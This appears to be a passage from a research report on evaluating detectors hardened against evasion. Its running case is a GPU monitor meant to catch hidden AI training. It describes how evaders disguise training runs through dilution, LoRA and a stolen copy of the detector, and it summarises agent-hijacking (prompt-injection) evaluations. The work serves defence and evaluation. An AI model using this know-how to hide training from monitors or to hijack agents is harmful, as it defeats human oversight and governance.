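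A held-out score measures resistance to an evasion after hardening against others, but not how much the hardening changed that resistance. In the running case, the score on low utilisation was only 59.1%, but that was about 48 points higher than the score of a detector trained on no evasions. The perfect score on disrupted timing was a gain of only 4 points. Some of these gains may come from features that Rahman and Tajdari added along the way.

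### Thirteen attacks on one detector

Novo and Morla also hardened their malware detector against 13 attacks separately, then tested each of the 13 hardened detectors on all 13 attacks. The attacks differ mainly in which features of a connection they may change:

- *duration* changes only the length of the connection
- *basic* changes the duration and the total packets and bytes in each direction, five features in all
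- *core* changes 27 features
- *all features* changes all 86

Most versions can only increase the values, because the assumed attacker can delay or add traffic but can't remove any. Some change only the features measured on the server's or the client's side. Two just multiply the duration by 20 or 100.

The table shows part of the results, as the percentage of malicious connections each detector missed. Every attack in it except "all features" only increases values.

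| Hardened against | Duration | Duration × 100 | Basic | Core | Core, server side | Core, client side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 | 91.9 | 58.9 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 65.7 |
| Duration | 1.6 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 70.1 | 91.1 | 26.8 |
| Basic | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 96.9 | 23.9 |
| Core | 28.5 | 97.4 | 16.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Core, server side | 22.5 | 69.1 | 32.3 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 61.1 |
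| Core, client side | 27.9 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 19.7 | 92.6 | 0.4 |
| All features | 36.1 | 97.6 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 91.1 | 37.7 |

Transfer can be positive, close to zero or negative. Hardening against the basic attack cut misses on the duration attack from 35.5% to 3.3%, a transfer of +32.2 points. Hardening against the all-features attack raised misses on the duration attack from 35.5% to 36.1%, but this difference could easily be chance, since the test set had only about 1,500 malicious connections. Hardening against the basic attack also raised misses on the server-side core attack from 86.1% to 96.9%, a transfer of −10.8 points.

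The full table has 156 pairs in which the detector was tested against an attack other than the one it was hardened against. Hardening improved resistance in 135 of them, made no difference in one and reduced resistance in 20, six of them by less than one point. The server-side core attack accounts for eight of the 20 losses, including the largest.

Some of the positive transfer may reflect extra false alarms. The original detector's precision was 92.7% on data with equal numbers of malicious and normal connections. Novo and Morla report only that no hardened detector's precision fell below 86%. A detector with 86% precision would have a false positive rate of about 15%, roughly twice the original's 7.3%.

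### Which detector did the attacks target?

The meaning of these figures depends on whether the attacker made new evasions for each hardened detector or reused old ones. Novo and Morla don't state this outright, but their results show that the evasions in the 13-by-13 table must be static attacks, made against the original detector and replayed against the hardened ones. In this table, the detector hardened against the all-features attack missed only 0.1% of all-features evasions. In their five-round experiment, however, new all-features evasions made against a detector hardened once got past it at least 90% of the time.

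The low miss rates therefore say little about an attacker who adapts to the hardened detector. The high ones are more secure evidence of weakness, because those evasions fooled a detector that nobody had designed them to fool. (The two attacks that multiply the duration are the same for every detector, since they don't use the detector at all.)

### Why resistance carries over, or doesn't

A detector hardened against one attack tends to resist other attacks that change the same features. The detector hardened against the core attack missed only 5.0% of the attack's server-side version and 3.1% of its client-side version, both of which change a subset of the same 27 features.

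Hardening against one attack doesn't always help against another, even when both change some of the same features. The all-features attack changes duration along with everything else, yet hardening against it didn't help when only duration was changed. Novo and Morla suggest that changing many features dilutes the effect of each one. The detector can learn to recognise the whole pattern of changes without learning to discount a long duration.

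Hardening can also make a detector rely more on features that an evader can still change. After hardening against the client-side core attack, the miss rate on the server-side version rose from 86.1% to 92.6%. This would happen if the detector had come to give less weight to the client's features and more to the server's. Novo and Morla didn't measure those weights, so this explanation is untested.

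Third, hardening may move the boundary between the classes in only one direction. One version of the duration attack could either shorten or lengthen connections. A detector hardened only on lengthened connections missed 9.4% of these evasions, while one hardened on both kinds of change missed 1.5%.

### When two kinds of resistance conflict

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some classification problems, resistance to one attack rules out resistance to another. The proof concerns a simple artificial problem.

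Suppose a classifier has to tell class +1 from class −1. One strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 for class +1 and −200 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 97.7% of the time.

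Now consider two attacks:

- A *spread-out* attack can change every feature by up to 0.04. This barely affects the strong feature, but it moves the average sum of the weak ones from +200 to −200.
- A *concentrated* attack can change the features by a total of 2, divided however the attacker likes. This is enough to move the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it could change the sum of the weak ones by at most 2.

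A classifier that uses the strong feature resists the spread-out attack but fails against the concentrated one, and a classifier that uses the weak features does the opposite. Combining the features doesn't help. After the spread-out attack, an example of class +1 has a strong feature pointing to +1 and weak features pointing to −1. An example of class −1 looks the same after the concentrated attack. Any rule that classifies one of them correctly gets the other wrong, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

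This proof applies only when the attacker alters inputs from both classes. In most detection problems, honest users don't disguise their activity as something forbidden. If the attacker alters only class +1 inputs, a detector can flag any input for which either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones points to +1. In the example, it would catch at least 95% of class +1 inputs under either attack, with a false positive rate of about 7%. Resisting both attacks then mainly increases false positives. However, an evader who could use both attacks at full strength at once would look exactly like a benign user.

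Tramèr and Boneh also studied mixtures, in which an attacker uses part of the allowed strength of each attack. For a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of pixel noise gives the attacker no advantage over choosing the better one for each image. Mixing noise with a small rotation or shift can work better than either alone. A classifier that resists two attacks separately may therefore not resist them combined, so a developer also has to test combinations, as Rahman and Tajdari did in round 4.

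The conflict was milder in their experiments on real images. Classifiers trained against several attacks at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than classifiers trained and tested on one attack. The exception was a set of handwritten digits with three kinds of noise, where accuracy fell to 52%. Part of the cause was *gradient masking*, in which training makes the slope of the loss a poor guide for attackers. The classifier seemed to resist two of the three kinds of noise until the researchers used attacks that don't follow the slope.

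### Why transfer depends on the strength of the attack

A developer can reach different conclusions about transfer depending on the strength of the attacks tested. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested this with image classifiers. They used 32 attacks, made up of five types at six or seven strengths each, and hardened classifiers against each type over the same range of strengths. Unlike Novo and Morla, they ran every attack afresh against every hardened classifier.

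One of the five attacks warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. Training against the three highest levels of warping generally made classifiers more accurate under strong warping and less accurate under all the other attacks. A test at a single, mild strength would not have shown this loss.

Strengths also need to be comparable between attacks. When Kang and colleagues deliberately used an unbalanced range of strengths in one comparison, two of the attacks looked more powerful than they were. They recommend starting at a strength so low that training against it hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images. The highest strength should either substantially reduce accuracy even after training or alter images enough to confuse people. For hidden training, the equivalent lowest strength is a disguise so light that hardening against it hardly affects performance on ordinary workloads.

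Most earlier work used attacks that limit how much each pixel can change, but these were not the best attacks to train against. Kang and colleagues found that training against attacks that instead limit the total size of the change, measured by the sum of its squares, gave slightly less resistance to per-pixel attacks and more resistance to everything else. A developer who can generate only one kind of evasion for training can use a matrix like theirs to see which kind helps most with the others.

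### From simulated attacks to real ones

Many hardening methods use simulated evasions, which change the numbers the detector receives without changing the underlying file or program. These are easy to generate in bulk, but a real attacker has to produce a file or program that works, so resistance to simulated evasions may not transfer to real ones.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied how hardening malicious-PDF detectors against one attack affects their resistance to others. Their main real attack was EvadeML, an automated search that rearranges a PDF's contents and runs each version in an isolated system to check that it is still harmful. They hardened each detector separately on simulated evasions and on evasions produced by EvadeML, then ran EvadeML again on 100 new malicious files.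 The table shows the percentage of these files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

| Detector | Before | Hardened on simulated evasions | Hardened on restricted simulations | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate (file content) | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |

Simulated evasions helped all three detectors. They helped the two that examine a file's structure much less than the real attack did, but helped the one that examines content slightly more. A developer can't tell in advance which result a new set of features will produce.

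The restricted simulations leave *conserved features* unchanged. Tong and colleagues use this term for features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, and they identified eight among SL2013's 6,087. With those eight fixed in the simulated attacks, resistance to EvadeML rose from 62% to 87%. The restriction keeps the detector from training on disguised files that couldn't do any harm.

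Conserved features are not enough on their own. A detector that used only the eight conserved features was completely resistant to EvadeML but performed poorly on ordinary files at low false positive rates. Custom attacks that exploited a flaw in how another detector read PDFs completely defeated its conserved features. A detector that had used conserved features only to restrict the simulated evasions it was trained on still resisted 98% of the custom attacks.

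Hardening on EvadeML itself gave narrow protection. Against MalGAN, an attack that adds harmless-looking features to malicious files, most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors caught nothing, so hardening either didn't help them or made them worse. Detectors hardened on the restricted simulations caught everything. This comparison favours simulation somewhat, because Tong and colleagues didn't turn MalGAN's changes into actual PDF files. But an attack that used real files, hiding malicious code inside harmless documents, also defeated most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors.

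One likely reason is that a single real attack uses only a few of the ways to evade a detector, while a simulated attacker can change any feature. This supports hardening on both real and simulated attacks, with the simulations limited to changes an evader could make.

### The same attacks, a different model

The same hardening can help one model and harm another. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Both versions use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests and the commands in its code, but one is a simple linear-type model and the other is a neural network. Two of the attacks they used conceal suspicious items in the app's code, and two disguise its permission requests.

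Transfer within a pair was often large. Hardening against either permission attack raised detection of the other by at least 42 points in the simple model and at least 19 in the neural network. Transfer between pairs depended on the model. The table shows the change in detection of the two permission attacks after hardening against each code attack.

| Hardened against | Simple model (points) | Neural network (points) |
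|---|---|---|
| Concealing a random selection of code items | +33 and +24 | −7 and −5 |
| Encrypting text in the code | +9 and 0 | −7 and −5 |

Berger and colleagues attribute the losses to retraining, which can bias a classifier towards the attack it has just learned. But their evidence for the losses is weak. They tested on 100 apps, so a loss of seven points is seven apps. They also report scores of both 61% and 58%, in different parts of the paper, for the unhardened neural network under the same permission attack. If the baseline can differ by three points, a change of five or seven could be noise. The large gains within pairs are much more convincing.

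Their results on simulated evasions agree with those of Tong and colleagues on structural detectors. MaMaDroid is a detector that analyses how the parts of an app call each other. Hardening it on either of two simulated attacks left its detection of two real attacks at zero. Hardening it on the real attacks raised detection to 77% and 96%.

### Newer tests on language models

Most of these experiments predate the use of large language models as classifiers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) tested classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, on tasks including spam detection. Each of its three attacks adds a short string of text to the input. The first picks the string at random, the second uses the model's internals to choose it, and the third searches for it without access to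 those internals.

After hardening, larger models often generalised better than smaller ones to a kind of attack they had not been trained on. They also needed fewer evasive examples to reach a given level of resistance, although each example took more computing power to train on.

Size alone didn't make classifiers robust, since an unhardened spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. At every size that Howe and colleagues studied, the attack succeeded more often when both attacker and defender doubled their computing power, though the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew.

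Their measure of success counts only the examples that a model classified correctly before the attack, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the result. But hardening changes which examples the model gets right, so the figures from before and after hardening can cover different examples. A developer measuring transfer should use only the examples that both versions classified correctly before the attack, or report plain detection rates on one fixed set.

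Maintainers of a deployed detector also have to check how each update affects its resistance to old attacks. This problem is known as *continual adaptive robustness*, and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) presents a defence for it. In the paper's example, a company deploys a classifier that resists small changes to pixels, and researchers later publish an attack that distorts the shape of the image. The company wants to update the model before attackers exploit the gap, without losing its resistance to pixel changes. Novo and Morla's detectors lost resistance to older evasions in later rounds when their training data left those evasions out.

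### The white-box round

In round 5 of the running case, which produced the study's strongest claim about transfer, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader full access to the round 4 detector. They compare this to a developer who infiltrates the regulator, steals the classifier and arranges the work to suit its exact rules. Some of the resulting disguises exploited how the detector divides time into windows. In others, the evader used a copy of the detector to decide when training was unlikely to be detected.

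The round 4 detector caught between 6% and 100% of these runs, depending on the strategy. Rahman and Tajdari then hardened the detector, holding out each of the two white-box families in turn. The detector caught 87.4% of the held-out family that trains the whole model and 42.6% of the one that uses LoRA. They conclude that once a classifier has learned a few such exploits, other white-box attacks become "much less effective".

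The results don't establish this, because they include no separate "before" figure for either family. The range from 6% to 100% covers both families together. If the round 4 detector caught 6% of the LoRA runs, the later figure of 42.6% is a gain of 37 points, but if it caught 80%, detection fell by 37 points. The change for the whole-model family is also unknown, although detection there can't have fallen by more than 12.6 points, because it ended at 87.4%.

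The 94% evasion rate before hardening is not directly comparable with the 57.4% that the LoRA family achieved afterwards, because the 94% comes from the most successful strategy and the 57.4% is an average over three variants. The most successful LoRA variant evaded the new detector at least 57.4% of the time, and possibly much more often.

Even with a "before" figure for each family, the cause of any change would be unclear, because three things changed between the two detectors:

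- The training data gained the other white-box family.
- The detector gained the new features for memory use at the start of a run.
- The benign data gained more recordings of large language models running inference on datacentre hardware.

The new features could improve detection even without the white-box training examples. The new benign data could reduce detection by training the classifier to treat some patterns it used to flag as harmless, but it could also reduce false alarms.

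The replayed evasions pose another difficulty because the evader designed them to exploit one particular random forest, and retraining produces a different one. Some may stop working simply because the new trees divide the data in slightly different places. The detector would then catch more of them even if it had learned nothing general about white-box attacks.

The LoRA and whole-model families of white-box attacks both dilute training with other work, and the detector had also trained on an earlier family of diluted training. When Rahman and Tajdari held out LoRA, the training data contained eight variants of the whole-model attack, yet the detector still missed more than half of the LoRA runs. They attribute this to LoRA's small footprint, which combined with heavy dilution leaves a signal barely above the noise. Hardening against the whole-model attack therefore didn't make the detector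 reliably resistant to LoRA, though it may have helped.

Elsewhere in the paper, Rahman and Tajdari are more cautious and call for further white-box rounds to find out whether resistance improves generally or whether an evader with access to the detector can always defeat it. Their results are consistent with either answer.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

They could measure the transfer between these two families with recordings they already have, using detectors that differ in one respect at a time. To find out how hardening against the whole-model family affects detection of LoRA, they would train the following five detectors and test each on the same LoRA runs, all held out from training.

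| Detector | Features | Benign data | Added disguised runs | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 4 | Round 4 | None | Starting point |
| 2 | Round 5 | Round 4 | None | Against detector 1: the new features |
| 3 | Round 5 | Round 5 | None | Against detector 2: the new benign data |
| 4 | Round 5 | Round 5 | Whole-model white-box | Against detector 3: transfer from the other white-box family |
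| 5 | Round 5 | Round 5 | The same number of new runs of older disguises | Against detector 4: whether white-box runs teach more than other disguised runs |

All five classifiers would also train on the undisguised runs and the evasions from rounds 1 to 4. Each would have its own threshold, set so that all five flag the same share of the same benign runs. The researchers would then swap the two families and repeat the experiment.

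The difference between the shares of LoRA runs that detectors 3 and 4 catch measures how much adding the whole-model family transfers. Suppose detector 4 catches 43%. If detector 3 catches 40%, adding that family hardly helped, and the other changes explain most of any improvement since round 4. If detector 3 catches 10%, the claim about white-box attacks has real support. The published results are compatible with either case.

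Training each detector with 50 random seeds requires 500 random forests in total, a modest amount of computing. Comparing the original round 4 detector with the retrained copies of detector 1 would also show how many of the evasions worked only on that particular forest.

The effect of the white-box runs might depend on which features and benign data the detector has. For instance, the runs might help only when the detector has the memory features. Testing for this dependence would require all eight combinations of old or new features, old or new benign data, and training with or without the other white-box family.

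Two attack families are too few to support a general claim about white-box attacks, however much compute is used. They provide only one transfer figure in each direction, and both families rely on dilution. A general claim would need several more families that work in different ways, preferably from separate teams. The teams would also have to design some of them against the hardened detector, since an evader who could steal the round 4 classifier might also steal its replacement.

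## Attacking the hardened detector afresh

In a leave-one-strategy-out test, the held-out examples are missing from the detector's training data, but they were made before the detector existed. Their makers were trying to evade an earlier version, or no detector in particular, so the examples are static attacks on the one being tested. A real evader may be able to study the current detector, or at least try things on it, before choosing a disguise. Measuring how well the detector performs against such an evader requires attacking it again after it has been hardened.

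### Why replayed evasions flatter a detector

Suppose a spam filter flags any message in which more than 5% of the words are misspelled, and a spammer writes 100 messages that stay under that limit. The company hardens the filter by lowering the limit to 3%, then tests it on the same 100 messages. The new filter catches 90 of them, because only ten happen to fall under the new limit.

The spammer notices that his mail isn't arriving, finds the new limit by sending test messages, and tries to rewrite all 100 messages to stay below it. He fails with 30 of them because they contain too many words that would give them away if spelled correctly. The other 70 get through. The same filter therefore has a detection rate of 90% on replayed evasions and 30% on new ones.

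An adaptive attacker can also reuse old evasions, so a well-run adaptive test should never give a higher detection rate than a static test on the same set of tasks. Developers should treat the static result as an upper limit. Static tests are still a low-effort way to check for forgetting.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, measured the difference in January 2025 in a study of agent hijacking, which is prompt injection that makes an AI agent do something harmful. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to known attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They designed the attacks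 on one random set of office tasks and measured success on others, so the attacks weren't simply tailored to the test. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings.

Old attacks may be an especially poor guide when the new system is much stronger than the old one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* compares how attacks carried over between 13 language models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. If detectors behave the same way, evasions made against a weak early version will tend to fail against a hardened one, even when better evasions exist.

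A test can therefore be demanding in two separate respects, the novelty of the strategy and whether the attacker aimed it at the current detector:

| | Evasions replayed unchanged | Evasions made against the detector under test |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy in the training data | Reveals faults and forgetting | Measures resistance to an evader who adjusts a known disguise |
| Strategy missing from the training data | Leave-one-strategy-out test | Measures resistance to an evader who is free to invent |

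Rahman and Tajdari's 20 held-out scores all belong in the left-hand column, including the white-box scores, because the evader had studied the round 4 detector and not its replacement. Each round's evasions were an adaptive test of the detector that came before them, but Rahman and Tajdari report no such test of the final detector. They invite other researchers to attack their released classifier and publish whatever defeats it.

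*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a second study of GPU monitoring, has a similar gap. It describes a detector trained on recordings of three evasion strategies and tested on recordings of a fourth. A recording can't change in response to the detector, so this test also measures only resistance to static attacks.

### AutoRobust: a new attacker in every round

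*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) used fresh attacks both to harden a detector and to test it at the end. The detector, part of a widely used commercial antivirus product, classifies programs by their behaviour. An isolated virtual machine runs each program for 150 seconds and produces a report of what the program did, such as the files it wrote, the commands it executed and the Windows functions it looked up. A neural network then classifies the report. The study used 26,200 programs, about two thirds of them malware from three families.

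AutoRobust uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking program. The attacker edits a malicious report one entry at a time and earns a reward as the detector's score falls. It stops when the detector labels the report benign or the budget of 1,000 or 2,000 changes runs out. Both budgets are generous, since the average report has about 1,000 entries. Ten changes were often enough to fool the original detector.

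The researchers ran 15 rounds. In each, they trained an attacker from scratch, added its evasive reports to the original ones and retrained the detector on both. They used a new attacker each time because the old ones often failed against the retrained detector. That failure was misleading, because new attackers using the same kinds of change still got past the detector.

Held-out evasions would have been misleading too, and a developer relying on them would have stopped retraining much too early. In each of the 15 rounds, the researchers tested the retrained detector on evasions they had kept out of its training data. It classified nearly all of them correctly every time, while the success rate of newly trained attackers fell only gradually. The held-out evasions came from the same attacker as the ones used for training, so the two sets had similar patterns.

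For the final test, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained another attacker from scratch, using reports that were new to both the attacker and the detector. They tested one detector that separates malware from benign programs and another that identifies the malware family. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Detector | Hardening | Success with 1,000 changes (%) | Success with 2,000 changes (%) |
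|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or benign | None | 73.8 | 80.2 |
| Malware or benign | Gradient-based | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| Malware or benign | AutoRobust | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Which family | None | 100 | 99.8 |
| Which family | Gradient-based | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Which family | AutoRobust | 0.0 | 0.5 |

(The paper's text gives the final success rate as always zero, but its own table has the two small exceptions at the larger budget.)

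Gradient-based hardening, the kind of adversarial training used for images, doesn't account for which changes a working program could produce, so it can train the detector on reports that no real program would generate. It barely helped here, but Tong and colleagues' PDF detectors gained a lot from training on simulated evasions, even unrestricted ones. The comparison also favours AutoRobust, because the final attacker used the same learning method and the same kinds of change as the attackers in AutoRobust's training.

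Hardening apparently did not worsen the detector's performance on unaltered reports, where accuracy was 99.0% before and 99.1% afterwards. But an accuracy of 99.1% would mean a false positive rate of about 2.7% if the test data had the same mix of benign and malicious programs as the whole collection and every error was a false positive.

The success rates in the table also come from edited reports, not working malware. Editing the reports took the researchers about 45 hours for a full session. They estimated that building and running a new program for every change would have taken about seven years on their equipment. They checked a handful of cases by hand to confirm that real programs could produce the edited reports. For the rest, the success rates depend on the editing rules being right.

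### What a closed list of changes makes possible

AutoRobust reduced attack success to nearly zero partly because its attackers had a short, fixed list of permitted changes. They could add entries to any category of the report and replace entries in every category except the Windows functions, where a replacement might break the program. They couldn't remove anything. If an attacker renamed a file, the software changed every other mention of that file to match.

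Under these rules, the functions that the malware originally looked up remain in the report however many entries the attacker adds. Hardening seems to have moved the detector towards evidence that the attacker can't remove. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used a tool that picks out the entries behind each decision, and found that after hardening the malware detector depended less on files and more on registry keys, functions and commands. In the detector that identifies malware families, functions became the most important category. Registry keys and commands can be replaced, though, so permanence explains only part of the shift.

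A fixed list also makes it possible to define robustness precisely. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call a detector *p*-robust if

*p* = 1 − (the success rate of the best possible attacker using only the permitted changes)

If the best attacker succeeded 2% of the time, the detector would be 0.98-robust, but the best attacker is hard to find. Reinforcement learning usually finds a good attacker but can miss a better one, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on the best attacker's. The 0.0% in the table means that one kind of attacker, trained for a limited time, found no successful attacks.

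The definition also covers only what is on the list. Several things fall outside AutoRobust's:

- changes to the malware's source code, which could remove entries from the report altogether
- edits to single characters, because the reports average 70,000 characters and learning to edit them at that level would have taken too much computing power
- behaviour that the report's summary doesn't record

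The virtual machines also had no network connection, so malware that needs one may not have shown its full behaviour. None of this makes the result wrong, but a malware author with the source code isn't limited to the list.

For hidden GPU training, it would be easier to compile a complete list of the evasion strategies available to a cloud tenant than of those available to a hardware operator, though the list would have to cover tenants who write their own GPU code.

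### Running an adaptive test

Official bodies agree that tests of this kind should adapt to the system, but there is no settled standard for how to run them. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles as a step-by-step plan for testing the measures that stop people misusing a model. In a January 2026 notice, CAISI (2026) was still asking for methods of measuring the security of AI agents. For a detector, a reasonable procedure would be:

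1. Freeze the detector and set its threshold on benign examples.
2. Choose the target tasks that the attackers have to disguise. Let them develop their methods on some and keep the rest for the final count.
3. Write down what the attackers may know, change and spend.
4. Recruit several attackers who work separately and didn't build the detector.
5. Log every attempt, including its cost and whether the detector flagged it.
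6. Check that each successful evasion still achieved its purpose.
7. Publish the share of tasks that evaded detection at each level of effort, together with the false positive rate.

#### Choosing attackers who differ

Testing a detector against several attacks adds little to testing it against one if they all work in the same way. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector to catch images altered to fool an image classifier. They trained it against one attack, then aimed that attack and three others directly at the detector. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and with a threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered images, the detector caught 38.8% of the altered images from the familiar attack. It caught 38.6% and 39.0% from two of the unfamiliar attacks, but only 2.7% from the third.

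The familiar attack and the two similar ones limit how much each pixel can change, while the last attack limits the total change to the image. On images this small, its limit also allowed larger changes overall, which may partly explain the gap. The order was reversed on another set of photographs, STL-10, where the detector caught 62.0% of images from the last attack and 46.9% from the familiar one. The developer can't tell in advance which kind of attacker will do best, so there is good reason to test with more than one.

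#### What the attackers know

The attackers should also know how the developer has hardened the detector. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) distinguish an attacker who knows everything about the model from one who also knows which defence protects it. They ran 15 attacks on 12 detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions. Combining several models didn't reliably make a detector more robust, and attackers who adapted to a simple combination could easily defeat it. A tester who doesn't know about the combination may miss this weakness.

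*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets a sensible minimum for testers' access. It describes how a developer could test whether people can get forbidden help from a chatbot, using testers who have at least as much access and information as real attackers would. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards, the testers get that description too. They can also use other AI models, a cash budget and any methods posted online.

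#### Setting the budget

The same plan lets testers submit as many attempts as they like, within a reasonable rate limit. They see the score of each attempt and can look for the easiest requests first. These terms deliberately favour the testers, because if they fail even with these advantages, that is better evidence that real attackers would also fail.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), which concerns tests of AI companies' security against very capable attackers, warns that vague guidance lets an organisation spend too little on an exercise or restrict it unrealistically and still claim to have complied. The attack budget should therefore give figures for people, hours, queries, computing time and money.

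An attempt to hide training can take little compute. Rahman and Tajdari's runs averaged about five minutes of GPU time. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would take about 83 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a small research group. A large developer that wanted to hide a training run could make far more attempts.

The budget should also specify what an attacker learns from each query. An attacker with a copy of the detector gets an exact score, while a cloud customer without one may learn only that the provider has suspended his account. It makes sense to test these two cases separately and publish both results.

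#### Counting successes and attempts

As with the examples in the catalogue, an evasion counts as a success only if it achieves its purpose. In its hijacking tests, CAISI counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the malicious task.

CAISI also recommends looking at each task separately. Its five example tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, and the average success rate of 57% does not show how widely success rates and potential damage varied among them. Evaluators could likewise break down a GPU monitor's results by the size of the training job, since a detector that misses only small jobs might be good enough for a rule about large ones.

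An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts will succeed about 93% of the time. Real attempts rarely fit this formula. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula would have given almost 100%. Some tasks evidently resisted repeated attempts much better than others, so a tester has to make the repeated attempts rather than calculate their success rate from the average.

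Repeated attempts matter less where a single flag triggers an inspection, so the log should record how many times the detector flagged each attacker before the first success.

#### Reporting a curve

One success rate at one budget can give the wrong ranking of two detectors. Suppose attackers try to disguise the same set of training jobs from each, with these (invented) results:

| GPU-hours spent per job | Jobs that evaded detector A (%) | Jobs that evaded detector B (%) |
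|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 100 | 60 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 35 |

A test that ended at 10 GPU-hours would favour detector A, even though detector B is far better against an evader with 1,000 GPU-hours. The curve for A is still rising steeply at 10 GPU-hours, a sign that the budget was too small.

The curve is more informative than the average time to an evasion, the kind of measure Ziegler and colleagues used for their contractors. An attacker who never succeeds has no evasion time to average. Leaving these attackers out makes the detector look weaker than it is, and if nobody succeeds, the average can't be calculated.

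How often attacks succeed is more informative than whether any attack ever succeeded. In the competition that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, or roughly 19,000 per model. Every model failed at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, which would matter to somebody choosing one.

### Strong detector or weak attacker?

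When every attacker fails, the attackers may be weak, as in false convergence. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences that looked strong in their developers' own tests. A developer therefore needs some evidence that the attackers could have found a weakness if one existed.

In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way of getting that evidence for image classifiers. They plant a weakness in a copy of the defended classifier and see whether the attack finds it:

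1. Take a test image and make many altered versions of it. Some have only small changes, and others have the largest changes that the threat model allows.
2. Keep the part of the classifier that turns images into features, but replace its final layer with a new one that separates the slightly altered versions from the heavily altered ones.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. Every heavily altered version is now a planted evasion, because it is within the attacker's limits and gets a different label from the original image.
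4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier, and repeat the whole process for other images.
5. Run a random search with about as many tries, for comparison.

An evasion exists for every image, so a competent attack should nearly always find one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. If the random search does about as well as the attack, passing is only weak evidence that the attack is competent.

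Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Stronger attacks had already defeated nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers defeated the other two. In one evaluation, the attack found a planted evasion only 4% of the time because of a fault in the code. The defence's reported accuracy under attack was about 60%, but it fell to 1% or less after the researchers fixed the fault and let the attack run for longer.

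Three of the 13 defences add a separate detector that rejects altered images, so a test can also be weak because its attack fools the classifier but doesn't account for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run the test twice. The attack must first find planted evasions that the detector accepts, then ones that it rejects. An attack that doesn't account for the detector will struggle to pass both. Tests of a spam filter or GPU monitor don't need this extra step, because the detector is itself the classifier under attack.

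Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. In one, the attack itself worked, but its developers had run it with the wrong labels, a mistake that the modified classifier couldn't reveal. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted.

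This doubt applies less to AutoRobust's final result. The same kind of attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time against both the unhardened malware detector and the one with gradient-based hardening, so it could clearly find evasions. But those detectors probably had many weaknesses, and an attacker that finds one of many might miss the last one left in a hardened detector. Planting an evasion in the hardened detector would directly test whether the attacker can find it.

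A GPU monitor's developer could try something similar with human attackers. The developer would make several copies of the hardened detector and train some of them to label one particular disguise as benign, choosing disguises that an evader could really produce. The attackers would get all the copies without knowing which ones had a planted weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, which here would mean starting with a very narrow weakness and widening it. If the attackers find narrow weaknesses in the altered copies but nothing in the real detector, their failure is good evidence that the detector is robust. If they can't find even the wide ones, the developer has learned only that the test needs better attackers.

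## What can be claimed about attacks nobody has tried

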